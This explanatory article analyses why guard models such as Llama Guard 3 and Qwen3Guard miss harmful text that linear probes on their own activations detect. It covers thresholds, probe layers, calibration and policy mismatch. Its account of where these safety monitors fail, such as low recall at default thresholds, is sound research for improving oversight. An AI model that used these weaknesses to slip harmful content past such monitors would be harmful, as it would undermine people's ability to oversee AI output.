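# When generative guard models underuse their own internal representations

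## How a generative guard model reaches a verdict, and how a probe reads its activations

A generative guard model, or guard, is a language model fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe by writing out its answer. Companies use guards to check what users type to a chatbot and what the chatbot is about to send back. Meta's Llama Guard, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are widely used open examples. Each started as a general-purpose language model, called its backbone, and still works by predicting the next piece of text.

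Llama Guard 3 8B, a Meta guard with eight billion parameters, averages an F1 score of 77.0 out of 100 on seven public benchmarks of harmful text. Missed harm and false alarms both lower F1. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) froze the same guard and trained a small classifier on its activations, the vectors it computes at each layer as it processes text. The classifier averaged 87.1. A readout gap is a difference like this one between the performance of a classifier on a guard's activations and that of the guard's own written answers. The gap may mean that the activations contain information about harm that the written answers don't reflect, or that the classifier has only learned the benchmarks' definition of harm, which differs from Meta's. Telling explanations like these apart requires knowing how the guard and the classifier each produce an answer.

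### From the prompt to the label

Suppose a user has forgotten how to kill a process in Linux and an assistant explains the kill command. Before Llama Guard 3 can check the assistant's reply, a program has to wrap the conversation in a fixed template, set out in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. The template begins with the task of looking for unsafe content in the agent's messages. A list of harm categories follows, with codes from S1 (violent crimes) to S13 (elections), plus S14 (abuse of code interpreters) for the 8B model. The conversation comes next, followed by the formatting rules. The guard must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the answer is "unsafe", list the codes of the violated categories on a second line. The template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the guard writes from there.

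The guard first splits all this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In Llama Guard 3 8B a vector has 4,096 numbers, and 32 layers work on it in turn. A layer doesn't replace the vector. It computes a correction and adds it on, so that a running sum passes up through the model at every token position. This running sum is the residual stream. With $h_{l,j}$ for the vector after layer $l$ at position $j$,

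$$h_{l,j} = h_{l-1,j} + a_{l,j} + m_{l,j},$$

where $a$ comes from attention, the mechanism that brings in information from other positions, and $m$ from a feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Attention in these models looks only backwards. The vector at the last position is therefore the only one that can draw on the whole template.

After the last layer $L$, the output layer compares the vector at the last position $N$ with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Each comparison yields a number, the token's logit, and a larger logit means a more probable token. For the verdict two logits matter, and their difference is the verdict score:

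$$s = z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}} = (w_{\text{unsafe}} - w_{\text{safe}}) \cdot \tilde{h}_{L,N}.$$

Here $w$ stands for the rows of weights and $\tilde{h}$ for the final vector after rescaling. If the program always takes the most probable token, and the two labels are the leading candidates, the guard writes "unsafe" exactly when $s$ is above zero. A guard's native verdict is the label it writes under its released prompt and default rule. The verdict therefore depends on whether a weighted sum of one vector, at one layer and one position, is above zero.

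The Linux conversation comes from *Tutorial*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in which LuisVasquezBSC measured a probability of about 0.00004 for "unsafe". That corresponds to a verdict score near −10, provided "safe" takes almost all the remaining probability. LuisVasquezBSC also warns that Llama Guard 3 8B writes a blank line before its label, so the verdict position is one token later than expected. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* model card describes using the first token's probability as the "unsafe" score and applying a threshold to it. A program that follows this description exactly measures the blank line instead of the label.

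*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a different template, which asks three questions and lists no categories: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the assistant refused, and whether the assistant's response is harmful. The guard answers each question with "yes" or "no" on its own line. This gives three verdict positions, and the guard's first two answers are already in its context when it reaches the third. A verdict score for response harm has to come from the logits for "yes" and "no" at that third position.

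Qwen3Guard's output also has several lines. In Qwen's model card for the 4B version, the guard answers a question about making a bomb with "Safety: Unsafe" followed by "Categories: Violent", and it adds a line on refusal when checking a response. The larger difference is a third label, "Controversial", which the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which application's policy applies. For benchmarks with only two labels, strict mode counts "Controversial" as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user prompts, the 4B guard scores 69.5 F1 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another prompt benchmark, it scores 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode. The report's headline averages use whichever mode did better on each benchmark, but someone deploying the guard on unlabelled text can't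 choose the mode that way. *PGuard* (2026), which includes Qwen3Guard as a baseline, uses strict mode throughout, so two papers can correctly report different native scores for the same guard.

### Training on verdict strings

Developers make a guard by collecting labelled texts, wrapping each one in the template, adding the correct answer and continuing to train the backbone on its usual objective. If $x$ is the filled template and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the correct answer, fine-tuning lowers

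$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \log p(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}).$$

The loss depends on harm only through the labels. Training updates weights in every layer, but only according to how those weights affect the output probabilities. The loss doesn't require information about harm in a middle layer to reach the last layer, beyond what the model needs to produce the verdict string.

Guard models are trained on very different amounts of data. For *Llama Guard* (2023), Inan, Upasani and colleagues started with Llama 2 7B and used 13,997 prompts and responses that Meta's in-house red team had labelled. They kept a quarter for evaluation and trained on the rest for 500 steps, about one pass. WildGuard's training set has 86,759 items, and Qwen3Guard's has over 1.19 million. At that scale, people no longer write most of the labels. GPT-4 labelled much of the WildGuard data, and in an audit of 500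 items its labels matched the human majority on 92% of prompt-harm judgements but only 82% of response-harm judgements. The Qwen team had several Qwen models vote on the labels. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used Llama 3 to label generated responses for Llama Guard 3.

The labels follow one developer's policy, whoever writes them. Under the first Llama Guard's rules, if a person expresses an intent to harm themselves, a reply without links to health resources counts as inappropriate even if it is entirely supportive. Llama Guard 3's default list of hazards includes specialised financial, medical or legal advice, and Qwen3Guard has a category for prompts that try to override a model's instructions. Some of these guards' verdicts will count as wrong on a benchmark whose annotators followed different rules, and Rao and colleagues concede that other guards may do worse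 on the WildGuard test set for this reason alone. Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 93.9 on English responses in Meta's own tests, compared with 77.0 on outside benchmarks. Some of that drop probably comes from differences in policy, but the texts differ too, so we can't tell how much.

To train Llama Guard to follow the category list in its prompt, Inan and colleagues took some training examples, deleted every category that the text violated, and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the guard couldn't memorise them. For a guard trained this way, "safe" means that the text breaks none of the listed rules. A violent text should therefore get the verdict "safe" if the list doesn't include violence, and that verdict is correct even if a classifier finds violence in the guard's activations.

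The mix of training examples also affects the verdict. The Qwen team noticed that doubling the proportion of safe examples made a guard more permissive on borderline texts, and used this effect to produce the "Controversial" label. They split the training data in half, trained a strict and a loose model on each half by varying the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, and applied both to the other half. They labelled a text "Controversial" when the two models disagreed, so the label marks texts whose verdict depends on the training mix.

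### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a frozen model's activations and compares it with a threshold. "Frozen" means that the model's own weights stay as they are. The researcher runs labelled texts through the model, saves a vector $x$ for each, and fits a weight vector $u$ and a constant $c$ so that

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(u \cdot x + c)$$

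is high for the harmful texts and low for the harmless ones. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a cut at $p = 0.5$ is the same as a cut at $u \cdot x + c = 0$. This is ordinary logistic regression, usually with a penalty on large weights.

The probe's formula has the same form as the verdict score. Both the probe and the guard's output layer are readouts, rules that turn activations into a decision. Fine-tuning on verdict strings fixed the output layer's direction and the vector it acts on, but the person fitting a probe can choose both.

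The first choice in building a probe is which layer to read. Jiao and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each layer of Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model. The middle layers had the best average F1, around 79, and the last layer scored lower. Their usual explanation is that middle layers hold abstract features of the text, while the final layers convert these back into predictions of the next token.

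A probe can read the vector at the last token, which has had access to everything before it, or the average of the vectors over all positions, called mean pooling. Averaging keeps a signal that appears briefly in the middle of a long text, but every uninformative token dilutes that signal. Jiao and colleagues used the average. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, a study of transcripts in which AI agents use software tools, used validation data to choose between the average and the last token. It also matters whether the model's input is the bare text or the text inside the guard's template, since only the template contains the policy that the verdict is supposed to follow.

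Probes have to be tested on held-out data because they can fit their training data so easily. A probe on 4,096 numbers has 4,096 weights, and with fewer labelled texts than that it can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Its score on the texts used to fit it therefore doesn't show how well it will do on new ones. Trying 32 layers and reporting the one that does best on the test set also inflates the score, though less severely. Jiao and Anderson avoided both problems by choosing the layer and the penalty strength on validation folds within the training data, refitting the chosen probe on all of that data, and scoring it on the test set only once.

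A test set drawn from the same benchmarks as the training set shares its topics, style and annotators' habits. Jiao and Anderson's linear probe on Qwen3-4B averaged 80.7 on unseen transcripts from six benchmarks that were also in its training data. When they excluded the tested benchmark from training, the average fell to 62.6.

The classifier that scored 87.1 is more elaborate than a linear probe. Jiao and colleagues used linear probes to select informative activations in every layer, weighted the layers by their probes' performance, and fed the result to a small neural network with two or three hidden layers. The score is evidence about what such a network can extract from the guard, which may be more than any single linear probe could.

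### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a guard reads 1,000 texts, of which 200 are harmful (the numbers are invented).

| | Guard writes "unsafe" | Guard writes "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Harmless texts | 30 | 770 | 800 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, 120 out of 150, or 0.80. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags, 120 out of 200, or 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2 \times 0.80 \times 0.60 / (0.80 + 0.60)$, or about 0.69, which is closer to the lower of the two. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the guard flags, 30 out of 800, or just under 0.04. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for models that write out their reasoning, explains that a guard with a high false positive rate blocks legitimate content and annoys users, while one that misses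 harmful content exposes them to it.

F1 depends on the share of harmful texts in the test set. If the test set had 8,000 harmless texts instead of 800 and the guard behaved the same, false alarms would rise to 300, precision would drop to 0.29 and F1 would drop to 0.39. Recall and the false positive rate would not change. An F1 score from a benchmark where half the texts are harmful is therefore a poor guide to performance on traffic where one in a thousand is.

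AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose three harmful texts have verdict scores of −1, −2 and −4, and three harmless ones have −3, −5 and −6. The harmful text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89, but the native verdict is harmless for all six texts because every score is below zero. Jiao and Anderson use a similar measure, rank accuracy, on matched pairs of transcripts that differ mainly in whether they are unsafe. It is the share of pairs in which the unsafe transcript scores higher, with ties counting as half.

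F1 has several versions. The 0.69 above is F1 for the harmful class. For the same 1,000 decisions, F1 for the harmless class is 0.93. Macro F1, the plain average of the two, is 0.81, and weighted F1, which weights each class by its size, is 0.88. Published tables don't always use the same version. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists Llama Guard 3 8B at 53.8 on ToxicChat, while Jiao and colleagues list it at 72.2 using macro F1. The two figures would be consistent if the first were F1 for the harmful class and F1 for the harmless class were about 91, which is plausible for a benchmark with roughly seven harmless prompts to every harmful one. The 77.0 and the 87.1 are both macro F1.

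## What counts as underuse: threshold, direction and location

Llama Guard 3 8B scores 77.0 with one readout and 87.1 with another on the same benchmarks. The readouts differ in the layers and positions they read, the weights they apply and the threshold they use, and any of these differences could produce the ten-point gap. The remedies also differ, since changing a threshold takes one line of code, while reading a middle layer requires access to the model's internals.

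### The guard's rule is one linear classifier among many

The verdict score of a text $x$ is $s(x) = (w_{\text{unsafe}} - w_{\text{safe}}) \cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the final rescaled activation at the verdict position. The guard flags $x$ when $s(x) > 0$. A linear probe on the same vector flags $x$ when $u \cdot h(x) + c > 0$. If $u = w_{\text{unsafe}} - w_{\text{safe}}$ and $c = 0$, the probe and the guard are the same classifier.

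Now let $M(r)$ be the performance of a readout $r$ on some population of texts, with the labels and the measure held fixed. The readout gap for a classifier $q$ is

$$G(q) = M(q) - M(\text{native}).$$

If $q$ is the best linear classifier on $h$ for that population, $G(q)$ can't be negative, because the guard's own rule is one of the candidates. It is zero only if no other direction or threshold does better, which would mean that fine-tuning had found the best linear rule for a benchmark the developer may never have seen. Some gap is therefore practically guaranteed, so its size, its source and whether it persists on new data are more informative than its existence. The gap can be negative for a probe fitted to a sample, because such a probe can do worse than the guard on texts from elsewhere.

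All this assumes that the written label follows the sign of $s$, a natural assumption for Llama Guard 3, which has only two labels. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) scores that guard this way, as the log-probability of "unsafe" minus that of "safe" at the verdict token.

Qwen3Guard is a harder case, mainly because it has a third label, "Controversial". A score built only from the "safe" and "unsafe" logits ignores the logit for "Controversial", so its sign doesn't determine which label the guard will write. Qwen3Guard's output also starts with a text tag instead of a label, so a threshold can't work at the first token. A program can apply one by reading the logits one step later, where the label comes, although *OpenGuardrails* (2025) argues that the tag rules out an adjustable threshold.

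### Four sources of a gap

A classifier can improve on the native verdict in four ways. It can keep the verdict score and move the threshold. It can weight the same vector differently, which changes the direction. It can read another layer or position, a change of location. Or it can be a more powerful reader, one that combines several layers or applies a non-linear function. Let $M_n$ be the native performance, and let $M_t$, $M_d$, $M_l$ and $M_p$ be the best performance available after adding each of these freedoms in turn. Then

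$$M_p - M_n = \underbrace{(M_t - M_n)}_{\text{threshold}} + \underbrace{(M_d - M_t)}_{\text{direction}} + \underbrace{(M_l - M_d)}_{\text{location}} + \underbrace{(M_p - M_l)}_{\text{reader}}.$$

Each family of classifiers contains the one before it, so none of the four terms can be negative on the population, though any of them can be negative on held-out data.

In a toy example, a guard's final vector has two coordinates, and its verdict score is the first coordinate. Four harmful texts have activations (1, 1), (−1, 2), (−1, 3) and (−2, 3). Four harmless texts have activations (−3, 1), (−3, 2), (−4, 0) and (−1.5, −1).

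| Rule for flagging | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate above 0 (native) | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 5 of 8 | 0.40 |
| First coordinate above −1.25 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 7 of 8 | 0.86 |
| First coordinate above −2.5 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 7 of 8 | 0.89 |
| Sum of coordinates above 0 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 1.00 |

No threshold on the first coordinate classifies more than seven of the eight texts correctly, because the harmful text at −2 scores below the harmless one at −1.5. This is the only one of the sixteen harmful-harmless pairs in the wrong order, so the verdict score has an AUROC of 15/16, or 0.94, even though the guard misses three of the four harmful texts. A new threshold fixes two of these three errors, and a new direction fixes the third.

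Location would matter if the guard's last layer had discarded the second coordinate. Seven would then be the limit for every linear classifier at the verdict position, and a linear probe would have to read the second coordinate from an earlier layer. A more powerful classifier would help if harm meant that exactly one of two features was present. No weighted sum of the two features separates those cases from the rest, but a small neural network can.

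Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured some of these steps in Qwen3-0.6B, a small general-purpose model. They asked it whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet the difference between its "yes" and "no" logits ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89. Fitting a single threshold to this difference raised accuracy to 81% on kinds of argument not used in the fitting. A linear probe on layer 18 reached 90%. The threshold therefore accounts for about 31 points of the 40-point gap between the model's answers and the probe, and direction and location together account for the other nine.

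Villuri and colleagues use this to diagnose answers that are no better than chance. If the logit difference still ranks examples well, the problem is the threshold. If only a probe ranks them well, the model has computed the answer, but its output direction doesn't capture it. If neither ranks them well, a linear readout can't recover the answer.

Gains from changing the location or using a more powerful reader deserve more suspicion than gains from changing the threshold, because the search itself can produce them. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) took random directions in a one-billion-parameter Llama model and used their usual procedure to pick the best of 17 layers for each. The average AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A random direction will align slightly with the right one in some layers, and the search picks one of those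 layers. A probe that scores 0.75 after a search like that is therefore only slightly better than a random direction.

The guard's earliest activations still contain every word of the text, so a large network trained on them could learn to classify harm from scratch, without relying on the guard's computation. If a network outperforms the guard only when it is large and trained on many labels, that gap is weak evidence that the guard underuses its representations.

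Different measures reveal different sources of the gap. A badly placed threshold can cause a gap in F1 but not in AUROC. Mishra and colleagues point out that any monitor catches more harm if it flags more, so they compare monitors at the same false alarm rate. The guard in the invented table of 1,000 texts flagged 120 of 200 harmful texts and 30 of 800 harmless ones. A probe matches that false alarm rate if its threshold is set so that it also flags 30 harmless texts. If the probe then catches 40 of the 80 harmful texts that the guard missed, but misses 12 of the 120 that the guard caught, recall rises from 0.60 to 0.74, a net gain of 28 texts. The 12 losses are also worth reporting, because they show that the probe hasn't simply recovered all the information behind the guard's verdict and added to it.

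### Recalibrated verdicts on regulatory compliance

The clearest threshold errors in guards come from a task their developers never trained them for. Sadhu and colleagues gave four guards cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. Each case paired a rule with a scenario, such as a company that kept personal data for 400 days when the limit was 90, and half the cases were violations. The scenario can go in the prompt slot, as if a user had typed it, or in the response slot, as if an assistant had written it. The HarmBench classifier in the table is a guard built to judge responses.

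| Guard | AUROC, prompt slot | AUROC, response slot | Native F1 | Recalibrated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 0.885 | 0.908 | 0.158 | 0.804 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.785 | 0.875 | 0.124 | 0.715 |
| HarmBench classifier 7B | 0.720 | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.656 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.689 | 0.749 | 0.265 | 0.580 |

Qwen3Guard flagged only 8% of the violations, but 89% of the cases it flagged were violations. It scored most violations higher than most compliant cases, but nearly all of both scored below zero. The recalibrated figures use thresholds chosen on all the labelled cases available for fitting in each area and tested on other cases. With thresholds chosen on only ten labelled pairs, Qwen3Guard reached 0.766 and WildGuard 0.691.

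The recovery looks less impressive for the two weaker guards, the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3. When half the cases are violations, flagging everything gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. Both guards score below that even after recalibration. Their F1 rises mostly because they flag more cases. Their AUROCs of about 0.74 mean that a violation scores below a compliant case in roughly a quarter of pairs, and changing the threshold can't correct that ordering.

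Sadhu and colleagues also tested an ordinary 8B chat model as a judge, with no safety fine-tuning for the role. Its AUROC was 0.901, close to Qwen3Guard's, but its native F1 was already 0.831. Fitting a threshold lowered its F1 on new cases to 0.817. The guards' thresholds were off because the guards had learned to reserve "unsafe" for a different kind of text.

Changing the slot doesn't fit any of the four sources, because it changes the activations themselves. On a separate set of professional questions, moving the text from the prompt slot to the response slot raised WildGuard's AUROC from 0.512 to 0.874 for finance and from 0.599 to 0.967 for medicine. Comparing a probe that reads the response slot with a verdict from the prompt slot would therefore show a large gap even without underuse, so both readouts have to start from the same input.

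The slot may also affect the table above. In a slot-by-slot comparison, WildGuard's recalibrated F1 is 0.702 for prompts and 0.814 for responses, so the 0.715 in the table probably belongs with the prompt-slot AUROC. If so, it understates how much a new threshold can help. A good ranking on this task doesn't show that a guard has applied the rule, since removing or swapping the rule barely changed the detectors' accuracy.

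### What calibration studies add

A guard is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. A guard that is always 95% confident and right 80% of the time has an error of 15 points.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards on twelve benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, at 14.4%. Llama Guard 3 averaged 16.1% on prompts and 24.0% on responses. Most predictions from these guards had a confidence above 90%. On prompts that attackers had written to get past safety measures, WildGuard had a calibration error of 34.9% despite an F1 of 92.8.

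Poor calibration and a bad threshold are different faults. Temperature scaling, one of the three repairs that Liu and colleagues tried, divides the logits by a positive constant $T$, which turns $s$ into $s/T$. This changes the confidence but not the sign of $s$, so every label and the AUROC stay the same. Temperature scaling can therefore improve calibration without closing any of the readout gap.

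Contextual calibration moves the threshold. It corrects for the guard's bias towards one label by flagging a text only when it scores higher than a blank text, $s(x) > s(\text{blank})$. Llama Guard 3 gave a blank prompt a 90.5% chance of being safe, so the new threshold on its score is $\ln(0.095/0.905)$, or about −2.25. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests guards on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that the F1 of Llama Guard 3 8B and ShieldGemma 9B, a Google guard, peaked at an "unsafe" probability of around 0.1, which is a score of about −2.2. The two thresholds may agree by chance, since the texts differ, but they suggest that zero is often too high for Llama Guard 3. *Poly-Guard* (2025), whose labels follow the published policies of online platforms, likewise found that guards tend to err towards missing harm on a balanced test set.

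A blank text does not reliably indicate the right threshold, though. The same correction raised Llama Guard 3's calibration error on responses from 24.0% to 30.6%, and WildGuard's on prompts from 14.4% to 24.1%.

Some faults are in the score itself. Liu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on real prompts followed by blank responses, which can't be harmful. The model gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after safe prompts and only 16.4% after unsafe ones. The score was meant to assess the response but largely followed the prompt, and a new threshold would reduce false alarms on these blank responses only by missing more harm in real ones. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) also found that paraphrasing a response changes guards' scores, more so in smaller models.

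Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the average error over seven benchmarks is 9.5% for Llama Guard 3 8B, 12.7% for Llama Guard 4 12B and 13.8% for Qwen3Guard 8B. Average log loss, which weights confident mistakes heavily, is 1.69 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.47 for Llama Guard 3.

Recalibration at the verdict position can fail for guards that write out their reasoning first, even if the model processed the evidence well earlier on. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards that handle images and text. The one that writes only a label had a calibration error of 4.3%. The one that reasons first had scores of practically zero or one in 99.8% of cases, probably because the reasoning had already settled the answer. This leaves almost no room to adjust its threshold. When false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless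 inputs, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall.

### Does a threshold error count as underuse?

There is a good case for counting a misplaced threshold as underuse, because a program that blocks harmful messages acts on the guard's label. When Qwen3Guard writes "safe" for 92% of violations that its own score mostly ranks correctly, the information is present at the last step of the computation but missing from the label, so it doesn't help the person relying on that label.

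The case against is that no guard can know the right threshold. It depends on how common harm is and on what mistakes cost. Suppose the score is a well-calibrated log-odds for data in which a share $\pi$ of texts is harmful. In deployment the share is $\pi'$, and missing a harmful text costs $k$ times as much as a false alarm. If nothing else changes, Bayes' rule puts the best threshold at

$$t = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} - \ln\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \ln k.$$

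If a guard is trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts and used on traffic where one text in a thousand is harmful, $t$ is 6.9 when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is a thousand times as bad, $t$ returns to zero. The same activations and output layer are badly wrong in the first setting and right in the second, so it would be odd to say that the model underuses what it represents in only one of them.

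The second answer is better for a question about internal representations. A threshold error wastes information in the score, but the output layer has already extracted that information, and anyone who can see the two logits can use it. The fair baseline for a probe is therefore the guard's verdict with a threshold fitted on the same labelled texts as the probe. If the gap then disappears, the guard needed a new threshold, and the probe showed no information beyond what was already in the score. For someone who receives only labels, the guard's performance at its original threshold is still what matters.

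### Differences in policy

A difference between the benchmark's policy and the guard's can look like any of the four sources. Suppose the second coordinate in the toy example measures how insulting a text is, and insults are harmful under the benchmark's policy but not under the guard's. The classifier that adds the coordinates labels all eight texts correctly under the benchmark's policy. Its direction fits the benchmark better than the guard's does, but the guard may have made no mistakes under its own policy.

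When policies differ only in strictness, adjusting the threshold should be enough. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* tests this with the 4B guard. Trained with two labels, the guard scored an F1 of 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis. Trained with a third label, "Controversial", it scored 80.9 on ToxicChat when that label counted as safe, and 90.9 on Aegis when it counted as unsafe. The two-label guard's single cutoff had been a compromise between benchmarks that draw the line in different places. The Qwen team suspects that some benchmark authors let borderline prompts through because the chatbot may still answer safely, while others want the prompts themselves blocked.

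*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) controlled strictness directly. Annotators sorted 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses into five levels of severity. A strict policy counts everything above the lowest level as unsafe, and a loose one counts only the top two levels, so the same text can get different labels. On prompts, Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode had a native F1 of 82.6 under the strict policy and 54.8 under the loose one. Refitting the threshold for each policy raised these scores to 83.0 and 67.1.

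Part of the remaining drop occurs because the share of unsafe texts falls from a half to a quarter, which lowers F1. But on the same prompts, the F1 of FlexGuard, a guard that Ding and colleagues trained to give severity scores from 0 to 100, fell only from 84.0 to 78.3. Qwen3Guard's score evidently doesn't order texts by severity as well as it separates harmless from harmful. Training on two labels may be one reason. When Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a model on "safe" and "unsafe" alone and refitted its threshold for each policy, its F1 on prompts averaged 64.3, compared with 77.9 after fine-tuning on severity scores. The models that learned severity scores also learned to write out their reasoning, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

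Refitting the threshold can also go wrong without anyone noticing. WildGuard's F1 on responses under the intermediate policy fell from 77.5 to 54.55 after Ding and colleagues chose a new threshold. Under that policy 37.5% of the texts are unsafe, so flagging every text would also score exactly 54.55. Almost any probe would look good against this recalibrated baseline.

Policies that differ in kind are harder to deal with than policies that differ in strictness. If a guard's developer lists specialised financial advice as a hazard, the guard will score lower on a benchmark that allows such advice than a probe fitted to the benchmark's labels. Calling this gap underuse would count following the developer's policy as a failure. But a company that deploys the guard has its own policy. If the guard's activations already separate the texts the company wants to block from the rest, the default verdict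 wastes information the company could use, whatever the developer intended.

Whether a gap between a probe and a guard counts as underuse depends on whether the guard was told which policy to apply. If the guard's policy was fixed in training, a probe that outperforms it on labels from a different policy shows that the guard's activations are useful for other tasks, not that the guard fails to use them. If the guard accepts policies in the prompt and ignores the one it is given, that is a failure, and a probe that separates the texts correctly under that policy would be good evidence of underuse. How well guards follow a supplied policy varies a great deal. The 8B version of *AdaGuard* (2026), which takes the user's own rules as input, was 88.4% accurate on policies with 51 to 100 rules. In *SafePyramid* (2026), guards that accept supplied policies were competitive only at the simplest of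 three levels, and their performance collapsed when rules depended on each other or came from unfamiliar frameworks.

Scoring both readouts on labels that follow the guard's own rules directly removes policy differences from the comparison. On Meta's test of English responses, Llama Guard 3's F1 is high enough that a probe could gain at most six points, compared with 23 on the outside benchmarks.

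## Probes trained on the guards' own activations

Researchers who trained probes on guards' activations tested them on public datasets, not on the guard developers' own tests. Every gap they found between a probe and its guard could therefore partly reflect differences between the dataset's policy and the guard's. Some of the largest gaps come from the simplest probes.

### A linear probe on Llama Guard 3

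Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, cut off the 1B and 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 after each layer in turn and fitted a linear classifier to the vector that came out. They call the method Layer Enhanced Classification. It uses a ridge classifier, which codes unsafe texts as $y = 1$ and safe ones as $y = -1$ and chooses the weights $u$ and the constant $c$ that minimise

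$$\sum_i (y_i - u \cdot x_i - c)^2 + \alpha \lVert u \rVert^2,$$

with $\alpha = 10$ to keep the weights small. For the 8B guard, this classifier has only 4,097 parameters.

Sawtell and colleagues took 2,500 unsafe messages from SALAD, a safety benchmark, and 2,500 safe ones from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with 25 chatbots. The LMSYS messages were all in English, came first in their conversations and were not flagged as unsafe. They trained the probes on samples of 5 to 3,000 texts, tested them on about 1,700 others and scored them by weighted F1.

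| Readout | Llama Guard 3 1B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Native verdict | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Probe on an early layer (4 of 16, 9 of 32) | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Probe on the best layer (7 of 16, 12 of 32) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Probe on the last layer | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The probe scores are slightly inflated because each is the best test-set result across all training sizes. But the probes outperformed the guards with very few labels. With 15 labelled texts, a probe on the best layer reached 0.77 for the 1B guard and 0.82 for the 8B guard. A probe on the last layer of the 1B guard reached 0.79 with only five.

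With enough training data, the advantage of middle layers that Sawtell and colleagues stress is only two points. A probe on the last layer gains 23 of the 25 points on the 8B guard and 29 of the 31 on the 1B guard, so most of the gap doesn't come from a failure to use the middle layers. Some of it may come from badly placed thresholds on the guards, which, unlike the probes' thresholds, weren't set using labels from this dataset.

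A guard can show a gap this large even if it doesn't generate text. Sawtell and colleagues also tested ProtectAI's DeBERTa v3, which detects prompt injection, or text written to make a model act against its instructions. Its classification layer outputs a label directly. The detector's F1 was 0.73, while ridge classifiers trained on its activations reached 0.94 at the last layer and 0.98 at earlier ones.

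The Llama guards probably score low because they miss harmful messages. Sadhu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 8B flagged only 0.2% of ordinary harmless instructions. If it had the same false alarm rate on the LMSYS messages, a weighted F1 of 0.71 means it caught about 46% of the SALAD messages. Some of the SALAD messages it missed may not break any of Meta's 14 rules.

### Learning the source instead of the harm

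Every unsafe text in this experiment came from SALAD and every safe one from LMSYS. A probe could therefore score well by recognising each dataset's usual topics and phrasing rather than harm. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), an evaluation of classifiers for malicious prompts, warns of this shortcut because many public datasets contain only malicious texts or only harmless ones.

The results for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a small chat model not trained as a guard, make the shortcut plausible. A probe on the fifth of its 24 layers reached 0.95, one point below the best probe on either guard. Either a small model represents harm in its early layers almost as well as a guard 16 times its size, or the two datasets are easy to tell apart for other reasons. A classifier that only counts words would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Sawtell and colleagues used only the guards and GPT-4o as baselines.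 Sadhu and colleagues ran such a classifier on TRIDENT, a set of professional questions, and it reached an AUROC of 0.999. One class consisted of requests and the other of advice, so the form of a text revealed its label.

Guards' scores also depend on the harmless texts used to test them. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), ShieldGemma has an AUROC of 0.99 when the harmless texts are ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. With XSTest's harmless prompts, which sound dangerous, its AUROC is between 0.76 and 0.86. When false alarms are limited to 1%, switching from Alpaca to XSTest lowers its recall from at least 0.80 to at most 0.31. The LMSYS messages are probably closer to Alpaca than to XSTest, so the probes' score of 0.96 may be lower on harder harmless texts.

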